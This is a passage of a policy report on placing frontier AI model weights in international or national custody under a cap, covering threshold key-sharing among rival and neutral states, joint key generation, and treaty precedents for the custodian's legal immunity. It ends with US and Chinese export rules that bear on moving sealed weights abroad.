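MacAskill gives the United States a majority because it dominates AI and could otherwise build AGI without partners. In return for accepting limits, the United States would share the cost, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The encrypted parts are meant to stop it from taking over the project once AGI exists. For the same reason, the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, and half of those centres would be in the United States. MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept the switches, and he has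 become more hesitant about the whole proposal since he first wrote it.

The original Intelsat also began with American dominance. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% from other members. From 1973, a new agreement capped the American vote at 40%. Key shares would be harder to renegotiate than votes, which members can change by amending a treaty, because an old key share keeps working until its holder destroys it.

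Critics of the AGI plan object that it would let the United States and a few friendly countries run the world's most important technology, and they doubt that China or many European countries would agree. Others doubt that a project with so many members could keep its technology secret. Splitting the weights partly addresses the concern about secrecy, because no member would hold a readable copy. It does little to answer the first objection, since China could join only later and would not hold a part of the weights.

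The decryption rule also does not match the division of votes. Two-thirds of nine founders is six, so if each founder held one share, any six could decrypt a model, with or without the United States. The United States, with 52% of the votes, would need five partners to decrypt anything, so it would probably demand extra shares. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect major states to insist on a veto when countries vote on rules built into AI chips, because the others could otherwise combine against them. In a k-of-n scheme, a state needs n − k + 1 shares for a veto, which is four under a 6-of-9 rule.

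### What a split key can't protect

A split key protects only the copies encrypted with it. If A set aside an unencrypted copy of Osprey before the engineers encrypted the declared one, the key holders have no control over it.

The weights are also exposed whenever somebody uses them. Once enough holders combine their shares, the computer running Osprey has the key and the readable weights, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy both. This is a serious weakness in Forethought's plan, which would run its models all the time, mostly for customers, but much less serious for a vault that opens its files once or twice a year.

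In principle, holders could run a model without decrypting it. Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to do arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute together while each sees only fragments that are meaningless on their own. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) reports that even the best encrypted methods made deep learning about a hundred times slower. At that rate, it would take about 1,600 chips to match the speed of sixteen running without encryption. The survey describes shared control through secure areas inside chips as hypothetical.

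An approach that takes less computation is to give each party some of the model's layers, unencrypted, so that running the model requires all of them. Martic, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting*, tested how well this protects a model. They trained image-recognition and game-playing networks, reset some of the layers, and measured how much retraining restored the original performance. The difficulty depended mainly on which part was missing and the type of model, and hardly at all on how many weights were missing.

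So a holder with most of Osprey might be able to rebuild the rest, though the networks tested were small by today's standards and the results might not carry over to a trillion weights. Osprey took 2×10^26 FLOP to train, and if rebuilding it took less than 5% of that, it would fit under the cap of 10^25. An agreement could close this gap with a separate limit on further training, as MIRI's draft does. Still, nobody needs to take the risk with a stored model, because encrypting the file and splitting the key takes almost no effort.

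### Who makes the key

In Shamir's method, one person starts with the whole key and hands out the shares. If that person keeps a copy, splitting the key does not stop them from using it alone. There are three main ways to deal with this, and rivals would do well to combine them.

**Joint key generation** needs no dealer. Each holder creates a secret on its own computer and contributes to a shared public key, which can encrypt the file but not decrypt it. The matching private key never exists in one place. *Thetacrypt* (2025), which presents software for such schemes, describes this approach as more secure than relying on a dealer but also more complex. It also reports that the American standards agency NIST is standardising threshold methods.

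Dividing control of a decryption key already works for small tasks. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), three sites pass a public key along a chain, and each adds its own contribution while keeping its secret share. Every site must then help to decrypt a result. A survival model for lymphoma patients fitted this way matched the unencrypted results to eleven decimal places. But the mathematics is easy to get wrong. According to a paper abstract published by IACR (2024), one of the only complete protocols written for elections is insecure.

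**A witnessed ceremony** makes cheating harder by letting many people watch. The best example is the ceremony for the internet's address system, where one master key authenticates the keys below it. *Inside the Room*, from ICANN, the organisation in charge, explains that staff and independent experts from around the world typically meet four times a year to use this key, following published procedures. CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) adds that external auditors also attend. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) records that the April ceremony took place in Virginia. The organisers broadcast the next one live from El Segundo, California, on 12 August 2026, and its agenda included destroying two old hardware vaults, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026).

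Much of the world relies on the internet's master key, which is kept in two American buildings, and that is encouraging. But anyone who misused that key would have to send out false signatures that others could detect. Someone who secretly copied Osprey's key could use it without leaving such a trace, and witnesses can't see what happens inside a chip.

**A hardware vault** is a tamper-resistant box that creates the key internally and never reveals it. The holders have to trust whoever built the box. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that two rival blocs each build a security chip to the same specification, and that the device lock itself if the two chips' outputs differ. Each bloc could also build a protective casing, with one fitting inside the other.

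Anderson describes how designers of sensors for monitoring nuclear tests dealt with the same distrust. Each sensor created its keys only after both sides had sealed it, so neither side could have seen the keys beforehand. To guard against hidden features, one side could build several devices and let the other dismantle a sample. If A built ten boxes, C could take apart nine at random and use the tenth. If one box were rigged, there would be a one-in-ten chance that C used it. Otherwise C would find the rigging, provided its engineers could recognise it.

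For Osprey, the holders should generate the key jointly, each on a device it trusts, with everyone's witnesses in the room. The trial decryption before A's deletion would then also test the shares. The holders should publish a fingerprint of each share, because otherwise a holder could sabotage a later opening with a false share and nobody would know whose was wrong. Whatever the method, the computer that encrypts Osprey will have the readable weights on it, so inspectors should destroy its drives afterwards.

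### A key for two rivals and three neutrals

Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, considered a treaty under which some action needs the consent of two members of an American team and two members of a Russian team. However many Americans agree, they can't act without two Russians. An ordinary 4-of-n rule, which accepts any four members, wouldn't guarantee this, because four Americans would be enough.

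A and C need the same protection, but a key split only between them would let them open Osprey without anyone else knowing. Suppose three neutral countries also hold shares. The negotiators can give A and C vetoes by allotting them more shares than the neutrals. The last two columns use the same invented 10% chances as before, with each country acting independently.

| Rule | Can A open Osprey without C? | Who can keep it shut? | Chance of a wrongful opening | Chance of a block |
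|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5, one share each | Yes, with two neutrals | Any three countries | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4-of-5, one share each | Yes, with all three neutrals | Any two countries | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5, one share each | No | Any country | 0.001% | 41% |
| 7-of-9, three shares each for A and C | No | A, C, or all three neutrals | 0.27% | 19% |
| 6-of-7, two shares each for A and C | No | A, C, or any two neutrals | 0.03% | 21% |

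C is unlikely to accept 4-of-5, although its numbers look attractive, because it lets A open Osprey without C if A can persuade all three neutrals. Of the three rules that give both rivals a veto, 6-of-7 looks like the best compromise. It requires A, C and two neutrals. Compared with 7-of-9, which needs only one neutral alongside A and C, it makes a wrongful opening about ten times less likely and a block only slightly more likely.

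The council's voting rule should match the rule for releasing the key. In the fifteen-member council described earlier, A's side has six votes, C's has five, and four states are unaligned. Requiring thirteen votes would mean that a project needs support from both sides and at least two unaligned states. With a lower threshold, the council might approve a medical project and then fail to get the key.

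Each country can reduce accidental losses by splitting its portion among three officials, any two of whom can recover it. *Crucial and Redundant Shares and Compartments in Secret Sharing* (2019) describes nested schemes of this kind. If each official has a 10% chance of losing a share, the country has a 2.8% chance of losing its portion. Under the 6-of-7 rule, the chance that lost shares lock everyone out would fall from 21% to about 6%. Splitting a portion this way does not help when a government refuses on purpose, because its officials will also refuse.

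Returning C's own model after A breaks the agreement requires a different key arrangement, because A would veto the return. The engineers could split the key to C's model a second time, among only C and the three neutrals, and require all four shares. Simmons describes "prepositioned" schemes that suit this case, in which even the combined shares are useless until someone supplies one more piece of information. The inspectors could hold that piece and release it once they confirmed a breach. C could then have its key within hours, but the agreement would need strict rules for the inspectors, because they could block the return by doing nothing.

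Finding three neutral countries may be harder than choosing the threshold k. A suitable country should not depend on either rival for defence or chips, and it needs to be able to protect a share from both rivals' intelligence services. Few countries meet both conditions. Formal neutrality is not enough. From 1970, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to governments around the world.

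Country B, which hosts the vault, shouldn't hold a share, because it already has the file within reach. The agreement should say how to replace a neutral country that joins an alliance or elects a government friendly to one side. The remaining holders can issue a new set of shares without that country, but they can't ensure that it deletes its old one. If the departing country and enough others secretly kept their old shares, they could still open the file. The safest course after a replacement is to encrypt Osprey again under a new key and destroy every tape that the old key could open.

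## Giving the custodian legal standing

Splitting the key limits what anyone can do with Osprey, but someone still has to lease the vault in country B, pay the guards and respond to police warrants. The law has to recognise that custodian as a legal entity with its own rights. Otherwise a court in country B could seize the tape to settle an unpaid electricity bill.

The drafters have to decide what kind of body the custodian will be, who will own the weights it stores, and what the host state will promise. No treaty settles these questions for model weights, so the precedents are arrangements for holding uranium, seeds and government databases.

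### Four kinds of body

The table assumes that a founding treaty, where there is one, grants the usual protections.

| Body | Who can sue it? | Who can tax it? | Who can search it? | Who can dissolve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New treaty organisation | Nobody, unless it agrees | Nobody, apart from charges for services such as water | Nobody, unless it agrees | Its members, under the treaty's rules |
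| Arm of an existing organisation | Nobody, unless the parent agrees | As above | Nobody, unless the parent agrees | The parent's governing body |
| Joint commission of two states | Depends on what the two states have granted | Depends on the same grant | The state it sits in, unless the treaty forbids it | Either state, by leaving |
| Private foundation | Anyone with a claim | The host state, unless it grants an exemption | Police with a warrant | A court or the official supervisor |

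Founders of a new treaty organisation can write the rules they want, but they may wait years for it to start work. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, but its implementing body, the OPCW, could not begin operating until the convention took effect in April 1997.

A custodian set up within an existing organisation could open sooner than a new organisation, because the parent's treaties already protect it in most countries. But the parent's mandate must cover the work, and the IAEA's statute, for example, is about atomic energy. The parent could also shut the custodian down. The UN Security Council created UNMOVIC in 1999 to inspect Iraq's weapons and ended it in 2007 with a single resolution.

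The United States and Canada have run a joint commission for their shared rivers and lakes since 1909, under a treaty that either can end with twelve months' notice. A and C could use a similar body for national custody, where it would own little more than seals and cameras. It would be a poor owner for a vault holding both countries' models, because either country could withdraw during a dispute, and they would then have to settle who gets the tapes.

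A private foundation is the quickest kind of custodian to set up, but it has the least protection against a government that wants what it holds. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get payment records from the American data centre of SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks. A host state can give a foundation stronger protection, as Switzerland did in 2004 for the Global Fund, which finances the fight against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. But a host that grants protection by its own decision may be able to withdraw it the same way.

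A treaty organisation is the better custodian for an international vault, even though it takes longer to set up. Founders who need to start sooner could use a branch of an existing body and agree at the outset when it must transfer the tapes to the treaty organisation.

### What makes an organisation a legal person

Legal personality means that an organisation can own a storage tape, sign a lease and bring a claim in its own name. A country can grant this in its own courts by passing a law. Personality under international law is harder to establish. The leading authority on it is the International Court of Justice's 1949 advisory opinion in Reparation for Injuries, which the UN General Assembly requested after the UN mediator Folke Bernadotte was murdered in Jerusalem.

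In Jerusalem in September 1948, members of an extremist group shot dead Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine. The UN wanted compensation from Israel, but until then only states had clearly been able to bring such claims. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) whether the UN could bring one.

The court answered yes in April 1949, in an opinion known as *Reparation for Injuries*. The UN Charter didn't expressly make the organisation a legal person under international law, but the judges reasoned that its members must have intended it to be one, because they had given it tasks, such as sending mediators into wars, that it could not carry out otherwise. The UN could therefore claim for its own losses and for those of the victim's family.

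Israel was not yet a UN member and could have objected that a treaty among other countries didn't bind it. The court held that fifty states, representing the vast majority of the international community, could create a body whose legal personality even non-member states had to recognize. Israel paid the UN $54,628 the following year.

A custody authority could rely on most of this reasoning. If agents of a member state stole Osprey, the authority would have a strong case for bringing a claim in its own name, because it couldn't guard weights without some way to pursue a thief. Its case against a non-member would be weaker, because fifteen states are not the vast majority of states and the court never said how few would be enough. The founders should expressly state the authority's legal personality in the treaty and ask important non-members to recognise it in writing.

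The authority also needs somewhere to bring the claim. Only states can be parties to contested cases at the International Court of Justice, so the authority would need an arbitration clause or a member state willing to sue on its behalf.

### Immunity and inviolability

Immunity protects an organisation from court cases, so if a guard hurts her back at the vault and sues, the court must dismiss the case. Inviolability forbids officials to enter the organisation's premises or take its property. Police who think a fugitive is hiding in the vault would need the organisation's permission to enter.

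Most later agreements copy the wording of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which the General Assembly adopted in February 1946. Under the convention, the UN's property is immune from legal process wherever it is and whoever holds it. The UN can waive this immunity in a particular case, but even then a court may not seize the property to enforce a judgment. UN premises and archives are inviolable. Governments may not search, requisition, confiscate or expropriate UN property, even by passing a law, and they may not tax it directly.

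These protections can be very strong and rather unfair. UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, starting an epidemic that killed about 10,000 people. The convention obliges the UN to provide another way of settling private claims, but the UN gave the victims no hearing. An American appeals court still upheld its immunity in 2016.

A custodian that copied this record would have trouble finding a host. People who live near the vault will want to know whom they can claim against if an attack on it damages their homes, and so will the parliament that has to approve the agreement. The authority should offer arbitration to outsiders and an independent tribunal to its staff. This would also protect its immunity. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights treated the existence of a reasonable alternative to court as an important factor in deciding whether a court could refuse to hear claims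 from workers at the European Space Agency.

Under these protections, country B has no lawful way to take the tape, so its officials can't pass off a raid as routine police work. The protections don't physically stop a government that is prepared to break the law, as Iran showed at the American embassy in Tehran in 1979.

### A vault in the United States

The United States is an obvious place for a vault because it has most of the closed models and some of the best security. But international organisations have recently lost some of their immunity there.

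In 2008 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank that lends to companies, agreed to lend $450 million for a coal-fired power station in Gujarat, India. Local fishermen and farmers, led by Budha Ismail Jam, sued the IFC in Washington, where it has its headquarters, saying the plant had ruined their livelihoods.

In *Jam et al. v. International Finance Corp* (2019), the US Supreme Court interpreted a 1945 American statute that gives designated organisations the "same immunity from suit" as foreign governments. Foreign governments were almost completely immune in 1945, but since 1976 people have been able to sue them in American courts over commercial activity. The corporation argued that its own immunity had stayed as it was in 1945, and the justices rejected this by seven votes to one, according to SCOTUSblog's *Jam v. International Finance Corp*. Perkins and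 Pei (2019), in *Jam v. International Finance Corp*, describe the ruling as a reversal of decades of precedent. Skadden's *US Supreme Court Construes Scope of Immunities in Jam* (2019) lists the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank among the organisations concerned.

The fishermen lost in the end. An appeals court decided in 2021 that their case was essentially about what had happened in India, so the exception for commercial activity in the United States didn't apply.

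American courts decide whether an activity is commercial by looking at its nature and ignoring its purpose, so the authority couldn't defend itself by saying that it works for world peace. At a vault in Virginia, for example, storing tapes without charge would probably not count as commercial, but selling Osprey's answers to a drug company probably would. The authority should therefore leave any paid use of a model to a separate body that owns none of the tapes. A disappointed customer could then sue that body without having any claim on the vault.

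*Jam* doesn't affect the parts of the 1945 statute that protect an organisation's property from search and confiscation and make its archives inviolable. The authority's other members should worry more about another provision, which lets the US president revoke, condition or limit a designated organisation's immunity, as the International Finance Corporation noted in its brief to the court. Country C would hardly send its best model to a vault whose legal protection an American president could revoke.

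The remedy is to write the immunity into the authority's own treaty. The justices treated the 1945 statute as a default rule and accepted that a founding treaty can grant wider immunity, as the UN's convention does. An authority based in the United States should insist on such a treaty before it receives any weights.

### Who owns the weights

A tape cartridge is an ordinary object that somebody owns, but the law treats the numbers on it differently because they are information. In 2014 the English Court of Appeal held that a company couldn't keep a customer's database until the customer paid its bill, because nobody can possess a database the way a garage possesses a car. Rules on depositing goods might therefore cover the tape that holds Osprey's weights but not the weights themselves. Copyright may not cover the weights either, since no person chose the numbers.

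Developers rely mainly on trade secrecy to protect their weights. World Trade Organization rules require members to protect information if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The drafters have to preserve that protection while the custodian holds the weights. They can arrange ownership in three ways.

Under a **deposit** arrangement, the company keeps ownership and the authority only stores the file. The best-known example is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, in the Norwegian Arctic, where gene banks keep spare samples of crop seeds. Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault* compares the system to a safety deposit box. Under the standard contract, the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Deposit Agreement* (2021), storing seeds does not affect property rights, and the seeds stay in sealed envelopes inside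 sealed boxes unless the depositor agrees otherwise. Norway may not pass them to anyone else without the depositor's instructions, except to a successor in title.

Much of the rest would be disastrous for weights. A depositor may withdraw its seeds at any time by written notice, and Norway must return them within a year. This worked well in 2015, when the war in Syria stopped a research centre from using its gene bank near Aleppo, but the same term would let Osprey's owner end custody by letter. Norway can also end a deposit with a year's notice if its policy changes. Even if its negligence destroys the seeds, it owes only the cost of packing and shipping new ones. That is fair for seeds, because depositors must keep duplicates elsewhere, but Osprey's owner will have shredded its duplicates and can't lawfully train a replacement.

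The company keeps its trade secret when it deposits the model, provided that everyone who handles the readable file owes a duty of confidence. Encryption is good evidence that the company took reasonable steps to protect the secret. If the company goes bankrupt, its liquidator inherits its rights under the contract, and the Svalbard wording would let the liquidator or a buyer collect the model. A custody agreement should bind every creditor and successor to the seal on Osprey. Country A would have to pass a law to that effect, because its bankruptcy courts would otherwise apply their usual rules.

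**Transfer of ownership** makes the authority the owner of the weights. If the company later goes bankrupt, its creditors can't claim the model, and A's government can't recover it by nationalising the company. The authority also takes over the trade secret and has to sue thieves itself. The contract should transfer the weights but leave the company its training methods, or the company's engineers might need the authority's permission to keep using what they know.

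A bank that accepted Osprey as security for a loan may keep its claim after the model changes hands. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can also undo a transfer made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing if the company was already insolvent and received too little in return. The authority's immunity might block such an order, in which case the lenders would demand compensation from A's government.

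Under a **trust**, the authority holds legal title but must use it for the benefit of others, perhaps the company and the member states. The World Bank already does this with money, for instance as trustee of the Global Environment Facility's fund. As trustee, the authority guards the secret and sues thieves, and the company can complain if it fails to. The authority's creditors could not claim Osprey. The company's creditors could claim only what the company was due, such as the model's return when the cap is lifted.

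Trusts come from English law, and many countries have nothing quite like them. China passed a trust law in 2001, but its courts might interpret a trust deed differently from English courts. Even English law rarely enforces a trust that exists only for a purpose, such as keeping a model locked away, unless the purpose is charitable. A treaty could override these laws, but it would then have to spell out most of the rules itself.

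Deposit looks like the best starting point because companies and their governments will accept it most readily. Its weakness is the owner's right to withdraw the weights. Once the drafters remove that right, the owner can do little with Osprey except sell its claim, so transferring ownership adds only modest protection.

### Estonia's databases in Luxembourg

Estonia has already put valuable data in another country under treaty protection. In 2007, cyberattacks knocked out its banks, newspapers and government websites, and according to Internet Policy Review's *Data embassies* (2026), it later considered keeping critical records abroad. It signed an agreement with Luxembourg on 20 June 2017. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that put the agreement to Luxembourg's parliament, contains the text.

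Luxembourg's government told parliament that the resulting "data embassy" is not legally an embassy and that the 1961 Vienna Convention on embassies doesn't apply to it. Law professor Mando Rachovitsa describes it as a one-off treaty regime that assigns diplomatic status to a data centre, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026). On either view, Estonia's protection against Luxembourg depends on the agreement's ten short articles.

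Articles 1 and 2 define the premises and make Luxembourg the landlord. Luxembourg must provide the space in full working order at an agreed rent and let Estonia's representative in. A vault's lease should also rule out eviction for late rent, because a landlord could use a dispute over money to gain access to the tapes.

Article 3 makes the premises inviolable, so no Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval. Luxembourg may presume that approval in a fire or another dangerous emergency. Every building needs such an exception, but at a weights vault, country B's security service could use a false alarm to get in. Guards should therefore accompany any fire crew, and inspectors should then check the seals and fingerprints and count the tapes. If a tape was unwatched long enough to be copied, the inspectors should assume that somebody has the encrypted file.

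Luxembourg must guard the site as well as it guards its own sites (Article 4), and the government promised parliament that physical security would meet NATO standards. A small host's usual standard may be too low for Osprey, so the authority should set its own minimum.

Article 5 gives Estonia's equipment and software licences immunity from every form of legal process. Because information might not count as property, Article 6 declares all the stored data to be Estonia's archives, which are inviolable whether or not anyone can own what is in them. The same article lets Estonia use encryption and couriers, forbids censorship or restriction of its communications, and gives it the same priority as embassies when lines fail. For a vault, these communications rules should expressly cover the signal that the seal sends every minute.

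Under Article 7, Estonia may not use the premises in a way that conflicts with the agreement's purpose or with international law. The equivalent article in the vault's agreement should ban AI chips on the site.

Disputes go to three arbitrators under Article 8. If one side stalls on appointments, the other must wait three months before it can ask the ICJ's president to fill the empty seats. Three months is quick for diplomacy, but A could be using a stolen Osprey within hours. The parties should appoint their arbitrators in advance and let them issue emergency orders the same day.

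Article 9 of the agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg allows amendments only if both sides agree. Either side can leave under Article 10 by giving 24 months' notice, which is ample time to build another vault. Luxembourg may hand the data only to Estonia's authorised representative. If nobody can identify one, Luxembourg must protect the data like its own archives until a legal representative appears. Estonia presumably wanted this rule in case of an invasion. A custody treaty needs a similar rule in case two rival governments both claim to represent country A.

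The agreement lacks two things that a weights vault would need. It gives individuals no immunity, so Luxembourg's police could arrest an Estonian technician for doing their job. It also can't bind countries that didn't sign it. Rachovitsa examines what other states may owe such a data centre under diplomatic law, the law of war and the general principle of sovereignty. This is now a practical question, because drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf region in March 2026, according to Internet Policy Review. A, C and country B's neighbours should promise in the custody treaty not to attack or hack the vault.

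### Uranium in Kazakhstan

An international body keeps its own dangerous material on a host country's soil at the fuel bank in Oskemen, Kazakhstan. The IAEA set it up as a last-resort supply for countries that can't buy reactor fuel elsewhere. The Republic of Kazakhstan's *On the ratification of the Agreement* (2016) gives the host agreement in a rough English translation, and the IAEA's *Circulaire d'information INFCIRC/916* (2017) has the official French text. The IAEA owns the uranium, up to sixty full cylinders, and pays one euro a year for storage. Kazakhstan recognises the IAEA's power to make contracts, own property and go to court. It exempts the uranium from tax, lawsuits, search, confiscation and expropriation, including by new legislation. But a Kazakh company operates the site, and Kazakh law applies unless the agreement provides otherwise. Outsiders need the consent of the IAEA's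 director general to reach the uranium, except for safety inspections, the operator's own work and emergencies. The operator must record and report each entry made under these exceptions. The IAEA may add its own locks, seals and monitoring equipment. Its officials have immunity, but the director general must waive it where it would obstruct justice and the IAEA's interests allow a waiver. The agreement runs for ten years from 31 January 2017 and renews itself unless one side gives a year's notice. If one side commits a serious breach, the other can end the agreement on the same notice, and the provisions needed for winding up stay in force.

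Country B's officials would have far less reason to enter a weights vault than Kazakhstan's officials have to enter a uranium store, because tapes don't pose the physical hazards that uranium does. The drafters can therefore drop the exception for safety inspections. They should also avoid letting a company from country B run the site, since its employees would be subject to that country's law and within reach of its police.

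### Newer laws on data embassies

Several countries now want to host foreign data. Monaco set up an "e-embassy" in Luxembourg, beside Estonia's, in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. India has explored an arrangement with the United Arab Emirates, and Singapore has looked at a site in India. Yet *Internet Policy Review* reports that Bahrain, in 2018, was the only country to have passed a data-embassy law.

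The main new text is Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law of April 2025, which the kingdom had not enacted when CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* last reviewed it. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* describes three types of site. A foreign government would run a "private hub", and authorised companies would run "extended hubs" under a foreign country's law. Both would need an agreement between the two governments. A "virtual hub" would need none, because a Saudi company would run it and apply the client's home law to the data. Middle East Briefing's *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law* notes that virtual hubs would lack the privileges these agreements bring, so they would be unsuitable for weights.

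EnterpriseAM mentions a period of 120 days for guest countries to retrieve their data. A country could remove four tapes in an afternoon, but finding another host and building a second vault would take much longer, so Luxembourg's 24 months is the better precedent. A host's statute, like the American one of 1945, is also weaker than a treaty because the host can change it alone.

Internet Policy Review's broader criticism is that data embassies rely on legal jurisdiction instead of physical control. It notes that even Estonia's data embassy depended on help from Microsoft, Dell EMC and other private suppliers. This criticism is weaker against a vault that holds only encrypted tapes and keeps the key shares abroad.

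### Clauses for a weights vault

| Clause | Closest precedent | Change for weights |
|---|---|---|
| The authority is a legal person | Kazakhstan agreement, Article III; the ICJ's 1949 opinion | Ask important non-members to recognise it too |
| Deposit doesn't change ownership | Svalbard contract, 5.1 | Remove the right to withdraw at any time; bind creditors and buyers |
| The authority and its property are immune from lawsuits, seizure and tax | UN convention of 1946; Kazakhstan agreement, Articles IV and VI | Put this in the treaty, so that no host can cancel it alone |
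| Officials may not enter without consent | Estonia agreement, Article 3 | Guards accompany fire crews, and inspectors check every tape afterwards |
| Stored files count as archives | Estonia agreement, Article 6 | Include storage logs and the equipment that holds key shares |
| The authority may use encryption and its own seals and sensors | Estonia agreement, Article 6; Kazakhstan agreement, Articles II and XIV | Forbid the host to block the seal's signal |
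| The host guards the outside | Estonia agreement, Article 4; Kazakhstan agreement, Article XIII | The authority sets the minimum standard |
| Staff have immunity for official acts | Kazakhstan agreement, Article X | Require a waiver when there is good evidence of theft |
| The site has one permitted purpose | Estonia agreement, Article 7; Kazakhstan agreement, Article IV | No AI chips; a separate body handles any paid use |
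| Private claimants get a hearing | UN convention of 1946 | Create the tribunal before the vault opens |
| The authority pays for lost or leaked weights | None suitable; Svalbard's cap covers only packing and shipping | Agree a value for each model and insure it |
| Arbitrators settle disputes | Estonia agreement, Article 8 | Appoint them in advance, with power to give same-day orders |
| The host gives long notice before ending the agreement | Estonia agreement, Article 10 (24 months) | All protections last until the final tape has left |
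| The tapes have a lawful recipient if a government collapses | Estonia agreement, Article 10 | Name the recipient, and keep the file sealed while rivals dispute the claim |
| Dangerous material stays under control if the authority closes | The Security Council's 2007 order to keep UNMOVIC's sensitive archives under strict control | Choose a successor or require destruction |
| Other states promise not to attack or hack the vault | None in either host agreement | A, C and the host's neighbours sign |

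## Winning consent at home against objections of sovereignty

Country A's government can sign a custody treaty, but its legislature, courts and companies also have to accept it. They are likely to object that the country is giving up a strategic asset, exposing its secrets to foreigners, taking private property, restricting speech, or obeying a body its voters never chose. The examples below come from the United States and China, because a custody agreement would matter little without them.

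### Giving up a strategic asset

This objection is much stronger against international custody than against national custody. Under national custody, Osprey stays within reach of A's own police. Once Osprey is transferred, A has no fallback if country C cheats.

The best reply is that A has already promised not to use Osprey. If A intends to keep that promise, it loses only its insurance against someone else's cheating, and an automatic return of the weights after a breach would restore most of that insurance. This argument should persuade a government that trusts the return clause, but it won't persuade one that thinks its lead in AI keeps it safe, which is roughly Treasury Secretary Bessent's position.

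The US government already uses export controls to decide who may receive a model. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told the American company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing regime.

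Those customers could only send the models questions. Giving the weights to an authority with staff from a dozen countries would go much further, so Congress or the Commerce Department would have to make an explicit exception. The ordinary export regulations may help a little, because they generally don't count sending an unclassified, end-to-end encrypted file abroad as an export, as long as nobody deliberately stores it in certain countries, including China. Handing over the means to decrypt it can still require a licence. Shipping Osprey's tape to country B might therefore be legally easier than giving key shares to foreign governments.

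### What China's export rules would allow

China is moving in the same direction. Officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July 2026 about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that the measures might go into the next revision of China's catalogue of restricted exports. On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology opened a public consultation on a proposal to add 23 AI technologies to the catalogue.

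According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), the draft's tests for large models include training compute of 10^26 FLOP, at least two trillion parameters (weights), or a global top-ten ranking in certain assessments. An American rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export closed weights trained with the same amount of compute, but the Trump administration dropped it four months later.

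A Chinese model trained with as much compute as Osprey, 2×10^26 FLOP, would meet the first test. One trained with 5×10^25 FLOP would be above a cap of 10^25 but might meet none of the tests. China's middling models above the cap could then be moved to a foreign vault fairly easily, while its best ones would need a licence.

China's draft export-control catalogue would ban the export of AI models trained on what Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) calls "national key sensitive data", and of AI agents built for defence or core government work. Beijing could make an exception without a new law, because the Foreign Trade Law lets ministries adjust the catalogue, as the Commerce Ministry explains in Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026).

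The ministry mainly tests whether restricted technology moves from China to another country, and selling online access to a model doesn't count as such a move. EconoTimes quotes a Beijing-based consultant who sees a preference for keeping research and intellectual property in China while selling access abroad. National custody fits that preference well, since the weights stay in China and foreigners could at most receive the model's answers. The draft also offers automatic licences for some deployments on a Chinese company's own cloud abroad. Xinhua reports that the ministry considers the risk in these cases relatively controllable. Beijing might therefore be more willing to accept a foreign vault if China held a veto over the key.

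A temporary rule, set out in MOFCOM's notice *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), already requires a company to register before it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there, or comes under foreign control. Depositing a model that nobody may use doesn't clearly fit any of these cases, though the ministry can add others. Registration can be quick. DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, six days after the rule began, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

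China's secrecy laws may be a bigger obstacle than its export catalogue. If officials classified a model as a state secret, anyone who took it abroad without approval would commit a crime. The Data Security Law of 2021 forbids people in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement bodies without permission. International inspectors are arguably neither, but a Chinese storage engineer would want written confirmation of that before answering their questions. The 2023 Counter-Espionage Law also covers documents and data that relate to national security, which could include almost everything inspectors want to know about Osprey's Chinese counterpart.

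China would need a law that protects people who speak to inspectors, whether custody is national or international, because inspectors must look for hidden copies no matter where the declared copy is kept.

### Foreign inspectors near secrets

Inspectors are a somewhat bigger problem under national custody because they have to stay beside the vault for as long as the seal lasts, whereas under international custody they leave after watching the handover. The best reply to fears of spying is that a vault without AI chips contains almost nothing to spy on. Inspectors can learn far more from data centres and engineers, and they need access to those under either kind of custody.

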